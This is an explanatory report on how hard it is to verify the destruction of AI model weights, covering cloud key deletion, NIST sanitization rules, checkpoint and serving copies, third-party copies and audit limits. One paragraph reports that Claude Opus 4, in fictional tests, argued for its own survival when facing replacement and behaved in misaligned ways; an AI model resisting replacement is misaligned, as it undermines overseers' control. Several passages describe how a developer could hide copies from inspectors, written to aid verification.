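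The case is old, and DigitalOcean was a small provider then. A stranger who found a few gigabytes of a 2 TB weights file this way could do little with them. But a customer who deleted a machine without asking for a wipe had no sign that its data was still readable.

### Why flash drives keep old data

Overwriting is less dependable on solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory. A flash drive must erase a whole block of used cells before it can write to any of them again, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. The drive's controller, a small built-in computer, therefore writes new data to a fresh location, updates its internal map and leaves the old data in place until it erases that block later. The controller also spreads erasures evenly over the drive, a practice called wear leveling. If a program "overwrites" a weights file with zeros, the drive may put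 the zeros somewhere else and keep much of the original.

Flash drives also contain more memory than they report to the computer. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the July 2025 draft of a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory, of which the user can address 900 GB. Old data can sit in the other 124 GB, which no ordinary write command reaches. A 2 TB weights file would need three such drives, and their hidden areas would add up to:

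3 × 124 GB = 372 GB

That is almost a fifth of the file. It is an upper limit, and the pieces would be scattered, but at two bytes per weight they could contain 186 billion weights.

In 2011 Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to erase flash-based drives, then read the memory chips directly to see what remained. Overwriting everything the computer could address twice usually erased the data, but not always. None of the methods designed for wiping a single file from a hard disk worked on flash. The drives' built-in erase commands worked when manufacturers had implemented them correctly, but some had not.

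Those drives are long obsolete, and the results don't show how much data a current drive would keep. The cause has not changed, however, and the NIST draft still warns that a user may be unable to overwrite all earlier data on flash. It recommends considering dedicated erase commands, which reach the hidden areas, but notes that the user must trust the vendor to have implemented them correctly. Such commands usually act on the whole drive, so a cloud provider can't use one to remove a single customer's weights from a drive that also holds other customers' files.

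### How deleting a key can erase every copy

Encryption offers a way around this, because a provider can leave the data where it is and destroy the key. Google Cloud describes its default arrangement in most detail. It splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypts each with its own key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", that chunk key with a second key, and protects the second key with a third:

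| Key | What it protects | Where Google keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk key | One chunk of data | Beside the chunk, in wrapped form |
| Wrapping key | The chunk keys of one service, for many customers | Keystore, Google's central key service |
| Keystore master key | All the wrapping keys in Keystore | Root Keystore, on dedicated machines in each data center |
| Root keystore master key | The keys in Root Keystore | Memory of those same machines, with a backup on devices locked in safes |

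To read a chunk, the storage system sends the wrapped chunk key to Keystore. Keystore checks that the service is allowed to use the wrapping key, then unwraps the chunk key and returns it. The storage system then decrypts the data.

If each chunk is 1 GB, the 2 TB weights file has 2,000 chunk keys of 32 bytes each:

2,000 × 32 bytes = 64,000 bytes

Destroying 64 KB of keys would therefore have the same effect as overwriting 2 TB of weights. It would also make replicas, stale fragments left by compaction and pieces in old snapshots unreadable, because Google replicates each chunk in its encrypted form, including for backup. Google Cloud says erasing keys lets it complete a deletion in Cloud Storage before it has overwritten the blocks. For backups, it says only that it "might" erase the key before the backup expires.

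That caution may reflect a problem with the default arrangement. Google can't destroy the wrapping key when one customer deletes a file, since other customers' data depends on it, and Google Cloud says it backs up these keys and can recover them indefinitely. Erasure therefore has to delete the chunk keys or some key close to them, but each wrapped chunk key is stored beside its chunk. If a backup copied both, deleting the key from the active system would leave a second wrapped copy in the backup, and Google would still have a wrapping key that can open it. Finding that copy inside an aggregate snapshot would be about as hard as finding the data.

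Google may have solved this. Most of its storage systems add their own wrapping keys between the chunk keys and Keystore, and if one of those covered a single file, Google could destroy it without affecting anyone else's data. Most backup files also have an extra key, but destroying it would presumably make everything else in the backup file unreadable too. Google's public description does not specify which key Google destroys when a customer deletes an object. A verifier should ask which key it is and how many copies of it exist.

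A developer can avoid the question by managing its own wrapping key. Google Cloud Key Management Service (KMS), AWS KMS and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault let customers create such a key, use it to protect their stored data, and later destroy it. Destroying it makes every chunk key wrapped with it useless, wherever the copies are.

Destroying the encryption key should make even a copy under a retention lock unreadable, because the lock preserves the encrypted bytes but does not affect the key. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* warns that destroying a key before the end of a retention period may break a legal requirement to keep the data readable. A developer with a five-year lock on its weights could therefore make them unreadable in weeks, so an inspector need not accept the lock as an excuse.

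### Where key deletion fails

The simplest failure is a surviving copy of the key. AWS lets customers keep their KMS keys in a cluster of hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store keys and do the encryption themselves). When a customer deletes such a key, AWS tries to remove it from the cluster but not from the cluster's backups, and a new cluster built from one of those backups might contain the deleted key. To remove the key completely, the customer has to look up when it was created and delete every backup that might include it. AWS also supports external key stores, which keep the key material in a system outside AWS. Deleting the key in AWS does not delete that material.

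Customers can also generate a key themselves and import it, so they may still have the original. Google lets a customer restore a destroyed imported key by supplying the same material again. AWS also allows this if the customer deleted only the imported material. Once the customer deletes the whole KMS key, no new symmetric key (the kind used to encrypt stored data) can decrypt the old data through AWS, even if it contains the same material, because AWS ties each encrypted item to the identity of the original key. Someone with the original key material and an encrypted copy might still be able to decrypt the data outside AWS.

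Some customers have supplied a key with each request instead of leaving one with the provider. This is the worst arrangement for a verifier, because the developer has the key and nobody can confirm that it has destroyed it. Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine* states that since July 20, 2026, customers can no longer use such keys to encrypt virtual disks, images or snapshots, and that Google will remove the feature from Compute Engine a year later. Customers can't change the key on an existing disk, so they have to take a snapshot, build a new disk from it under a different key, and then delete the old disk and the snapshot themselves. A developer that skipped the deletions would still have its weights on both disks and in the snapshot, under two kinds of key.

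Copies under different keys are common even without a migration. According to Google Cloud, its default encryption uses several keys for each disk, a separate master key for each group of snapshots, and another key for each machine image. Destroying a disk's keys would therefore leave its snapshots readable, along with any copy in another account or with another provider. An inspector who watches a developer destroy a key learns only that the data under that key is unreadable, and needs other evidence that all the weights were encrypted under it. AWS's key service, KMS, cannot supply that evidence because it does not record what a key has encrypted, so the customer has to reconstruct this from past usage.

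Key deletion has no effect on weights that someone has already decrypted. A developer that downloaded the file to an office computer would still have it. A running machine may also keep reading an encrypted disk after its owner schedules the key for deletion. When a machine opens the disk, KMS decrypts a data key for it, which the machine can keep using without contacting KMS again. AWS cautions that resources protected this way are unaffected until the KMS key is next needed. An engineer could open the disk on Monday, schedule the key's deletion in front of an inspector on Tuesday, and copy the weights off the disk on Wednesday. The inspector would have to make sure that every machine with access to the disk had shut down first.

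### How long it takes to destroy a key

All three providers make customers wait before a key disappears, because an accidental deletion would be as damaging as losing the data:

| Service | Waiting period | Default | Removal from the provider's own systems afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | No deadline stated |
| Google Cloud KMS | 1 to 120 days, or 0 to 120 for imported keys | 30 days | Within 45 days, including backups |
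| Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | No deadline stated |

Google Cloud commits to removing the key material from all its infrastructure within 45 days of the scheduled destruction time. With the default waiting period, that gives:

30 + 45 = day 75

This is much shorter than the 180 days Google allows itself for ordinary data. In the earlier example of a developer whose monthly backups could keep the weights until day 544, scheduling the destruction of a single customer-managed key on day 0 would make all the backups permanently unreadable by day 75, provided that the same key protected them all. Customers can't use the key during the waiting period, but they can cancel the destruction and restore it. Google Cloud allows waiting periods of up to 120 days, which would move the limit to day 165. Customers choose the period when they create the key, so an inspector should check that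 setting early.

On AWS, the wait can be up to 24 hours longer than the one the customer chose. A key that exists in several regions takes longer, because the customer must delete all its replicas before the waiting period for the primary key begins. This takes 60 days at the default settings and 14 at the shortest. AWS keeps the key material encrypted in durable storage when it is not in use, but its guide to deleting keys gives no date by which those stored copies are gone. AWS records in the customer's activity log when someone schedules a deletion and when the deletion happens, so an inspector could check for the second entry after the waiting period.

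AWS customers can delete only the keys they created, not those that AWS manages or owns, including the keys used for S3's default encryption. A developer that kept the default therefore has no key it can delete in front of an inspector.

Closing an AWS account is no substitute for deleting its keys. AWS says that the keys in a closed account become inaccessible, but also that KMS never deletes a customer's key unless the customer has scheduled its deletion and the waiting period has ended. A key could therefore outlast the account, even if nobody can use it. A verifier should insist that the developer schedule the keys' deletion and wait for it to finish before closing the account.

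In Azure, the wait can be impossible to shorten. According to Microsoft, the customer sets the period when it creates the vault that holds the key and can't change it later. Microsoft says that if a feature called purge protection is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can permanently delete a key during that period. The feature is optional in general, but most Azure services that use the vault, including Storage, require it. So a developer whose weights in Azure depend on a vault with the default 90-day period could delete the key on day 0 and still recover it until day 90, and even a government couldn't have it destroyed sooner.

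### What NIST's guidelines ask for

Much of the vocabulary that providers and auditors use for destroying data comes from NIST Special Publication 800-88. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, though many companies use it too. The second revision came out on September 26, 2025, and replaced the edition of December 2014. It defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on storage media infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. The guidelines distinguish three methods:

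- Clear protects against simple recovery through the drive's ordinary interface. The usual technique is to overwrite every location the user can address.

- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially usable. Dedicated erase commands and cryptographic erasure, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, can both qualify.

- Destroy gives the same protection against laboratory recovery but leaves the media unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

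The July draft assumes that a state can use the best laboratory techniques. A rival state searching discarded drives for frontier weights would also have the motive, so clearing would be too weak. Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure software company Blancco, quotes the final version as preferring purge to clear whenever possible. The draft also advises against shredding or pulverizing drives that hold data above the lowest level of sensitivity, because modern drives store data so densely that a small fragment can still contain some.

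None of this directly helps cloud customers, who have no physical access to the drives. NIST mainly addresses this by covering logical storage, meaning systems such as cloud storage that hide the underlying physical media. The draft says that cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option for such storage and rules out the destroy method. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, interprets the final version to mean that cryptographic erasure is the only viable method for virtual storage. Both companies have a commercial interest in how their customers interpret the guidelines.

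Under the draft, cryptographic erasure requires that the data was encrypted before it was stored, that the organization knows where the keys are and sanitizes every copy, and that the wrapping keys can be sanitized too. If a copy of a key exists elsewhere, in a backup or in escrow, the organization should not rely on the method unless it is highly confident about how and where others stored and managed that copy. A developer using Google's default encryption could hardly confirm this for itself, because Google can recover its wrapping keys indefinitely. According to NIST's announcement of the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the revision also clarifies when keys managed outside the device are potentially acceptable.

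The encryption must also be strong enough. BitRaser gives the minimum in the final version as 128 bits. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about:

3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 11 trillion years

Google uses 256-bit keys for nearly all stored data and says that this type of encryption remains resistant to quantum computers at 128 bits or more. Connolly reports that the final version is more cautious about data that stays sensitive for a long time, because future advances in computing might make cryptographic erasure inadequate. An AI model will likely be outdated long before then, so for weights a leaked key is a much bigger worry than a broken cipher.

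The revision also separates verification, which checks whether the sanitization technique ran to completion, from validation, which determines whether the data is gone to an acceptable standard. Verification can be as simple as reading a tool's status report. In the draft's example, the owner of a flash drive overwrites it with ordinary writes. The operation passes verification if all the writes succeed, but it should fail validation because the hidden area may still hold a lot of data.

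Verification would confirm that the key service had destroyed the key to the weights. Validation would also have to establish that every copy of the weights was encrypted with that key, that nobody had another copy of the key, and that no one had exported the weights unencrypted. NIST leaves this judgment to the organization that owned the data, which normally wants the data gone. When the owner might want to keep the data, an outside verifier would have to make the judgment, and seeing the key destroyed could be only part of its evidence.

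NIST recommends a certificate for each piece of media, recording its serial number, the method and technique used, and the person who checked the result. The draft warns, however, that such records may show only that particular items were sanitized, not whether the organization sanitized everything that ever entered its systems. The certificates would be far more useful to an inspector who also had a complete list of the drives in use before the deletion.

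### Google's retired drives

Cloud providers have to deal with the data left on drives that fail or become obsolete. Google's director of data center information security, Pescitelli (2025), wrote in *The future of media sanitization at Google* that the company had relied for nearly two decades on "brute force disk erase", which overwrites the drive. The October 2025 announcement said that Google would start moving the following month to relying fully on cryptographic erasure.

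He gives the size and complexity of modern drives as the reason. Overwriting a 30 TB hard disk at 300 MB per second takes:

30 TB ÷ 300 MB per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

Deleting a key typically takes a fraction of a second. Pescitelli says the old process was also wasteful because Google physically destroyed any drive that failed its checks after overwriting. With the new process, Google can reuse more drives and recover materials such as the neodymium in their magnets.

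Google's main public document on deletion doesn't mention the change. In the text, which dates from May 2024, Google Cloud still says that staff overwrite each retired drive with zeros, confirm that it is empty, and crush or shred drives they can't erase. The document cites the 2014 edition of NIST's guidelines, which the 2025 revision has replaced, and a US Defense Department manual associated with repeated overwriting, a practice the NIST draft says to avoid. An inspector who relied on Google's document in 2026 would probably misunderstand what happens to drives that once held the weights. Google has not said when it expects to complete the change, so both methods may be in use.

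For ordinary customers the new method is probably about as safe as the old one. Google encrypts the data once in its storage systems and again on the drive, with separate keys. Someone who bought a used drive from Google would need both the drive's key and the chunk keys to read the data, and even then would have only scattered fragments of any large file.

Cryptographic erasure is harder to verify than overwriting, though. An inspector could check overwritten drives by reading a random sample of them, since they should be full of zeros. A cryptographically erased drive contains what looks like random data whether or not Google has kept the key, so the evidence has to come from the key systems. Pescitelli says that Google uses "independent verification mechanisms" to make sure the drive keys are permanently gone, but he does not say whether anyone outside the company operates them.

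## Copies of model weights outside the storage account

When a provider destroys the keys and wipes the drives behind a developer's storage account, it removes only the copies in that account. Developers also copy a model's weights to many other machines to train, test and sell it, and some of those machines belong to other organizations.

### Checkpoints from the training run

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and some of them fail along the way. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint every few hours so that engineers can restart from the latest one. To resume exactly where training stopped, they need more than the weights. They also need the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how to adjust each weight, and this state takes up more space than the weights themselves. According to *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving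 checkpoints faster, the weights of a large model typically take two bytes per parameter and Adam, the usual optimizer, adds 12. For a model with one trillion parameters:

(2 + 12) bytes × 10^12 = 14 TB

That is seven times the size of the 2 TB weights file. The ratio was about the same for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that volunteers and several companies trained on a French government supercomputer in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, each full checkpoint was 2.3 TB, while the weights alone were 329 GB. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours for about three and a half months, which would come to roughly 850 checkpoints and almost 2,000 TB if training never stopped. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, says that one copy of the model took up 48 of the 384 chips, so the chips also held eight copies at a time.

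Few developers publish what happens to checkpoints afterwards, but Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives some evidence. Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, monitored the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, and counted 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days. Each wrote about 1.3 TB:

523 × 1.295 TB ≈ 677 TB written

Storage use grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly because of checkpoints. The team must have deleted some files, but 510 TB is enough for about 390 complete checkpoints. Lablup counted checkpoints by detecting bursts of writing in the storage traffic, so the count may be slightly off.

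An early checkpoint is much weaker than the finished model, but a developer can use its optimizer state to continue training. Suppose a developer destroys a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train and keeps a checkpoint from 90% of the way through. Repeating the last 10% of the training would take 10^24 FLOP, which is the limit on new training in both the MIRI draft and Miotti's proposal. If inspectors counted only the new computation, the developer could rebuild the model without exceeding the limit.

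Developers also copy checkpoints off the training cluster. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model that a small team trained on an eight-chip machine rented in October 2026. A program on another computer downloaded the newest checkpoint about every two hours, and a second program archived one on a local disk every 10,000 training steps. Once the final checkpoint was safe, the rented machine shut itself down. An inspector who looked only at the cloud account afterwards would probably have found neither the machine nor the checkpoints. Frontier developers work on a far larger scale but have the same reason to keep a copy away from hardware that might fail.

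### Versions made after training

Customers rarely use the model that comes straight out of the main training run. Developers first train it further on smaller, specialized datasets, a stage called post-training, and often produce several versions for different purposes. Each version normally has a complete set of weights, except for an adapter, which is a small file of changes that works only with the original model. Deleting the original makes an adapter useless but leaves every full version intact, and a post-trained version is usually worth more than the original.

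Moving a model between these stages can create further copies. A checkpoint from a large run consists of many files, one for each group of chips, and a job with a different number of chips needs the data divided differently. Engineers call this resharding. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, counted how often it was necessary over six months on an AI platform at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok:

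| Reason for resharding | Times in six months |
|---|---|
| Resuming the main training run | 1,870 |
| Moving to another training stage | 13,080 |
| Testing the model | 19,844 |

ByteDance used to run scripts that downloaded a checkpoint, divided it differently and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. Each run could leave another copy in storage, with a different name and layout. Wan and colleagues built a system that divides the data while loading it, so no extra file is needed. The figures cover image and video models as well as text models, so they do not show how many copies one frontier model would leave.

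Developers also make smaller versions of a model by rounding its weights. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the file for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 805 GB, or about half a byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 3.2 TB. An inspector searching for files of about 3.2 TB would miss the smaller version.

Its hash would not match the original's either, but comparing the two models' outputs might still identify it. The Agaram team converted a checkpoint to a different file format, gave both versions the same text, and compared their logits, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word. The scores differed by at most 0.0051, and both versions ranked the same word first at every position. An inspector with access to both the original and a suspected copy could run the same test, though a heavily rounded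 copy would match less closely.

### Copies on the machines that run the model

To answer users' requests, a machine loads the weights from storage into its main memory and then into the memory of its chips. Many operators also keep the file on the machine's own drive so it can restart faster. One machine can therefore hold three copies.

Zhu and colleagues describe this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before the model goes into service, their software divides the weights among the four chips of a machine and saves the result to disk in exactly the layout the chips need. A helper program then reads these files into main memory while the rest of the system starts. In chip memory, each chip holds 217 GB:

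4 × 217 GB = 868 GB

The total is larger than the 805 GB file because the chips duplicate some of the weights and use a less compact format. Zhu and colleagues also copied the model directly from the chips of one machine to those of eight others, which took about 0.32 seconds. The storage service would have no record of these eight copies, since the eight machines did not read them from storage.

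Unlike copies on drives, copies in memory disappear when the machine loses power. Stopping the program that runs the model may not clear them, because operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs them again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model started in about 11 seconds whether its weights were on a network drive or a local one, because the machine's memory still held them from an earlier load. Lablup found that restarted training sessions on the Solar Open cluster reused data that a previous session had left in memory. To clear the memory, an inspector should have the machines switched off.

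DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 its two main models ran on about 227 machines on average and 278 at peak, each with eight chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these figures. DeepSeek spread each model over several machines, so chip memory held fewer complete copies than there were machines. At night it reassigned some machines to research and training. If these machines kept the weights on their drives, an inspector who checked only the machines serving users during the visit would miss those copies.

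Newer systems may keep fewer copies of the weights. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps one copy in a pool of memory that every server in the cluster can read directly. In the systems it was compared with, each server holds its own copy. Huawei's engineers describe using a similar pool in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The weights still have to reach the memory of each group of chips that runs the model, so switching off the pool would not remove every copy.

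### Copies held by other organizations

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies. AWS's Bedrock service offers models from several developers, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. This is meant to reassure customers that the developer won't see their data, but it also means that the developer has to ask AWS to list or delete the copies of its weights there.

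A developer that sells through several clouds has to make this request to each of them. The deletion periods in the clouds' customer contracts may not apply, because the developer is a supplier rather than a customer, and a separate supply agreement presumably governs the weights. The public list of regions where a model is sold suggests where copies might be, but an inspector would need the supply agreement, which is usually private, to learn who must delete the weights, by what date, and whether backups must be deleted too.

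Customers of these services can create further versions. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), a draft for its European Sovereign Cloud, says that a model is available by default only in the region and account where it was created, but customers can copy some types to other regions. A company may also share a model with another account. A customer's version of a frontier model could therefore outlast the developer's own, in a region where the developer never sold the model.

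Training can also involve other organizations. Five organizations, including a telecom company and a storage manufacturer, shared the monitoring of the Solar Open cluster. An inspector would want to know which of them could also read the checkpoints.

A government customer may want the model on a network with no outside connection. The developer could not delete that copy remotely, so someone with access to the site would have to erase it, and the developer would have to rely on that person's word. Inspectors from a rival state would be unlikely to get in. The government holding the copy might itself have promised to see the model destroyed.

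Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, hold no copy of the weights if they only send questions over the internet and read the answers. They may need a copy if their tests examine the network's internal workings or retrain it, unless they work on the developer's machines. An inspector should ask for every evaluation agreement and, if an evaluator received the weights, for a record of their return or destruction.

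### Old weights that developers keep on purpose

Some copies survive because the developer has promised to keep them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". From that date, the commitment also covers models in significant internal use. It does not mention training checkpoints or experimental models that saw little use.

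Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. The company also cites safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it doesn't mean destruction. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Keeping the weights also makes it possible to bring a model back.

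Storing a 2 TB file costs only a few hundred dollars a year, so cost is hardly a reason not to keep a model's weights. Anthropic says it cannot afford to keep running every old model for the public, because that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its website can still use the model, and others can request access through its programming interface. Anthropic does not promise the same for future models. An inspector therefore cannot infer from the word "retired" that a model's weights have been deleted, or even that the model has stopped running.

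In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed Anthropic's policy of preserving model weights and said it went further than anything he had seen at other AI labs. Other developers may well keep old weights without saying so, since it costs them little and lets them repeat old experiments. Developers that publish their weights do more to preserve them in practice, because other people then keep copies.

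Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its released models has no exception for a law or treaty requiring destruction, though such a law would presumably override it. If states ordered a model's destruction, they would also give up any safety benefit that comes from assuring models that retirement isn't permanent. That benefit is uncertain because it depends on how models respond to such assurances, but keeping a sealed, supervised copy would preserve more of it than destruction would. The policy is also good evidence that a preserved copy of each released Anthropic model exists, so a verifier can ask where it is.

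### Published and stolen weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a deletion request can reach only the copies in known places. Anyone can download BLOOM, for example, and BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states* offers a 2.51 TB checkpoint with its optimizer state, so an outsider with enough chips could resume the training too. Some projects publish checkpoints from the whole run. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the developers of Apertus-8B released one for roughly every 210 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training, up to 15 trillion:

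15 trillion ÷ 210 billion ≈ 71 checkpoints

Other organizations then publish their own versions. vLLM's *DeepSeek-R1*, a guide to running that model, lists reduced-precision versions from the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD. If DeepSeek removed its own files, those versions and every private download would remain. A government could order hosting sites to take the files down, which would make new copies harder to get but would not affect copies already downloaded. Nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded the files.

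Stolen weights are also beyond the developer's reach, and the developer may not know about the theft. It could then delete every copy it has and honestly but wrongly state that the model no longer exists. An inspector could ask for records of security incidents, but a theft by a skilled thief might not appear in them. A rival state that had stolen the weights could keep its copy while demanding proof that the developer had destroyed the model.

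In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains a second network to give similar ones. The second network has different weights from the original, and its size and design can differ too. Anthropic says that illicit distillation lets developers copy the abilities of frontier models without equally strong safeguards, and that the company has reduced the rate of such attacks by more than 90%.

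A file could be classed as a copy or direct descendant of a model if making it required the original weights, as rounding and further training do. Distillation can work from the model's answers alone, and the distilled model would remain after the original weights were destroyed. A rule requiring the destruction of a model's weights would not cover distilled models unless it explicitly included them. Deciding which models to include would be difficult, because AI-generated text is now common in training data and many models have learned something from others.

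### An illustrative count for one model

Some rough arithmetic shows how many copies a single model could have. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters for 100 days and, like the BLOOM team, saves a checkpoint every three hours. It keeps one in ten:

100 days × 8 saves a day = 800 checkpoints, of which it keeps 80

Suppose also that the developer saves ten post-trained versions at two bytes per parameter and makes two smaller files of the one it releases, at one byte and half a byte. It serves the one-byte file, which takes up 1 TB, from 300 machines, slightly more than DeepSeek's 2025 peak. Each has the same memory as a machine in the Solar Open cluster, with eight chips of 192 GB:

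8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB

Each machine holds three copies of the 1 TB file: one in chip memory, one in main memory (about 2 TB), and one on its drive.

The other assumptions are guesses. Two outside clouds each store the file in three regions and serve it from 50 machines. A government site has one stored file and four machines, and two evaluators have one file each. The developer also keeps two full-size files in a preservation archive.

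| Where the copies are | Number of copies | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints with optimizer state | 80 | 1,120 TB |
| Post-trained versions | 10 | 20 TB |
| Reduced-precision files | 2 | 1.5 TB |
| Developer's serving machines | 900 | 900 TB |
| Two outside clouds | 306 | 306 TB |
| Government site | 13 | 13 TB |
| Evaluators | 2 | 2 TB |
| Preservation archive | 2 | 4 TB |
| Total | 1,315 | about 2,370 TB |

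The count leaves out the main file and the replicas, snapshots and backups that storage services make. It also leaves out any copies the developer doesn't know about, such as a stolen file or one on an engineer's own drive. Most of the 80 checkpoints are unfinished versions of the model.

Nearly two-thirds of the copies are in the memory of the 404 serving machines, and switching the machines off would remove them:

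1,315 − (2 × 404) = 507

Wiping the 404 drives would leave 103 stored files. The developer could delete 94 of these itself, including the checkpoints and the preservation archive. The other nine would be held by the two clouds, the government site and the evaluators, and any one of these files would be enough to run the model.

The result depends most on the number of serving machines and how many checkpoints the developer keeps. Keeping all 800 checkpoints would add 720 copies and bring the checkpoints alone to 11,200 TB. Storing them would cost about $258,000 a month at the $23 per terabyte assumed earlier. Keeping only the last five would cost about $1,600 a month, and the final one would contain the complete trained model.

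## What audits, logs and cryptographic proofs can establish

Suppose the developer in that example reports that it has deleted all 1,315 copies and gives an inspector a folder of evidence. The folder would mostly contain records that cloud customers already collect for their own auditors, since no one issues a standard document for the deletion of model weights. Each record supports a narrower claim than the developer's:

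| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the inspector must trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not found" response | These credentials can't open an object of that name now | The provider | Old versions, soft-deleted data, other names and accounts |
| Object inventory | What the provider's index lists in the chosen buckets on one date | The provider, and the developer that disclosed the buckets | Disk snapshots, the provider's backups, undisclosed accounts |
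| Access log | Who read, copied or deleted the file while logging was on | The provider and whoever controls the log settings | Earlier reads, and what readers did with the file afterwards |
| Deletion certificate | Someone accepts responsibility for stating that a deletion happened | The signer | Copies the signer doesn't know about or is hiding |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The provider's controls worked in the cases the auditor tested | The auditor, and the provider that supplied the records | Most individual deletions, and the customer's own settings |
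| ISO 27001 or 27018 certificate | The provider's procedures met a standard when auditors checked them | The certifying firm | The fate of any particular file |

### Logs and certificates

Google Cloud records what members of a customer's organization do in Cloud Audit Logs, and what Google personnel do in Access Transparency logs. An inspector would want both, since either group could copy the weights.

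Access logs often start too late. Providers generally don't record every read of a stored file unless the customer turns this on, because a busy bucket can receive millions of reads a day. If the developer uploaded its weights in January and turned on read logging in March, the log won't show any reads from the two months in between.

Even a complete log is better evidence of copying than of its absence. A 2 TB download on the night before the delete request would strongly suggest that someone copied the weights. But a serving machine that loads the weights every morning creates a routine log entry, and if an engineer then copies the file from that machine to a portable drive, the storage service's log doesn't record it.

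A deletion certificate has mostly legal value, because the signer may face a penalty if it is false. It is worth more when the signer has no reason to keep the model. If the two clouds, the government agency and the two evaluators in the example all signed certificates, the developer could keep one of their copies only with the help of a signer willing to lie. None of the five could certify anything about the 94 files that the developer itself deleted.

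### What auditors test

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, meaning its procedures and technical safeguards. According to *SOC 2 Trust Service Criteria*, a Type I report evaluates the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report also evaluates whether they worked, typically over six to 12 months. Every report covers security, but availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. The criteria on disposing of data are in the confidentiality and privacy categories, so an inspector should check which categories a report covers before relying on it as evidence of deletion.

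METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is a public audit report on an organization that evaluates AI models. The auditor assessed the design of METR's security controls for one software platform as of August 1, 2025. An inspector who received a similar report from an evaluator with a copy of the weights would learn that the evaluator's controls looked sound on one day, but not whether it had deleted the copy.

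AWS publishes a SOC 3 report for the general public, but its SOC 2 report, which covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, is confidential. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*, a page that gives Salesforce customers access to AWS's report, requires readers to accept binding terms before opening the report. Inspectors from another state might be unwilling or unable to accept those terms.

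An AWS SOC 2 report covers only the services AWS manages, not what customers deploy or configure, according to *Learning from the AWS SOC 2 Report* by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The audit therefore does not cover a customer's settings for versioning, soft delete or retention locks.

Auditors also test only a sample of deletions. Thoropass, a compliance company that guides firms through SOC 2 audits, asks each firm to list the customers who left, the deletion requests or the data whose retention period ended during the review period, depending on the firm's policy. The firm then provides its internal tickets recording the work for a sample of those deletions, as Richards explains to Thoropass's clients in *ER-71 Sample*.

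Suppose a provider carried out 5,000 deletions during the period and 50 of them left data behind. If an auditor picks 25 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50 is:

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

An auditor who samples 25 of 5,000 deletion tickets has a 0.5% chance of picking the model developer's. Even if the sample includes that ticket, the ticket can be complete while the data is still in a backup. It shows that staff completed a procedure, which is closer to what NIST calls verification than to validation. Unless the auditor compares the ticket with the backup catalog, the sample provides no evidence about backups. Thoropass's clients are mostly smaller than AWS or Google, whose auditors may do more, so an inspector should ask the auditors directly whether they checked the backups for any of the deleted data.

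Long deletion periods make deletion harder to audit. If a provider allows itself 180 days to clear its backups and the audit covers six months, almost no deletion requested during those six months will have reached its deadline by the end. The auditor would have to sample requests from the previous period instead.

The period when the weights were deleted may also not have been audited yet. If the latest report covers the period to the end of September and the developer deletes its weights in November, the provider can offer only a bridge letter, which Google Cloud describes as an attestation by its own management about material changes since the last report. KPMG warns that automated compliance tools may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it is effective.

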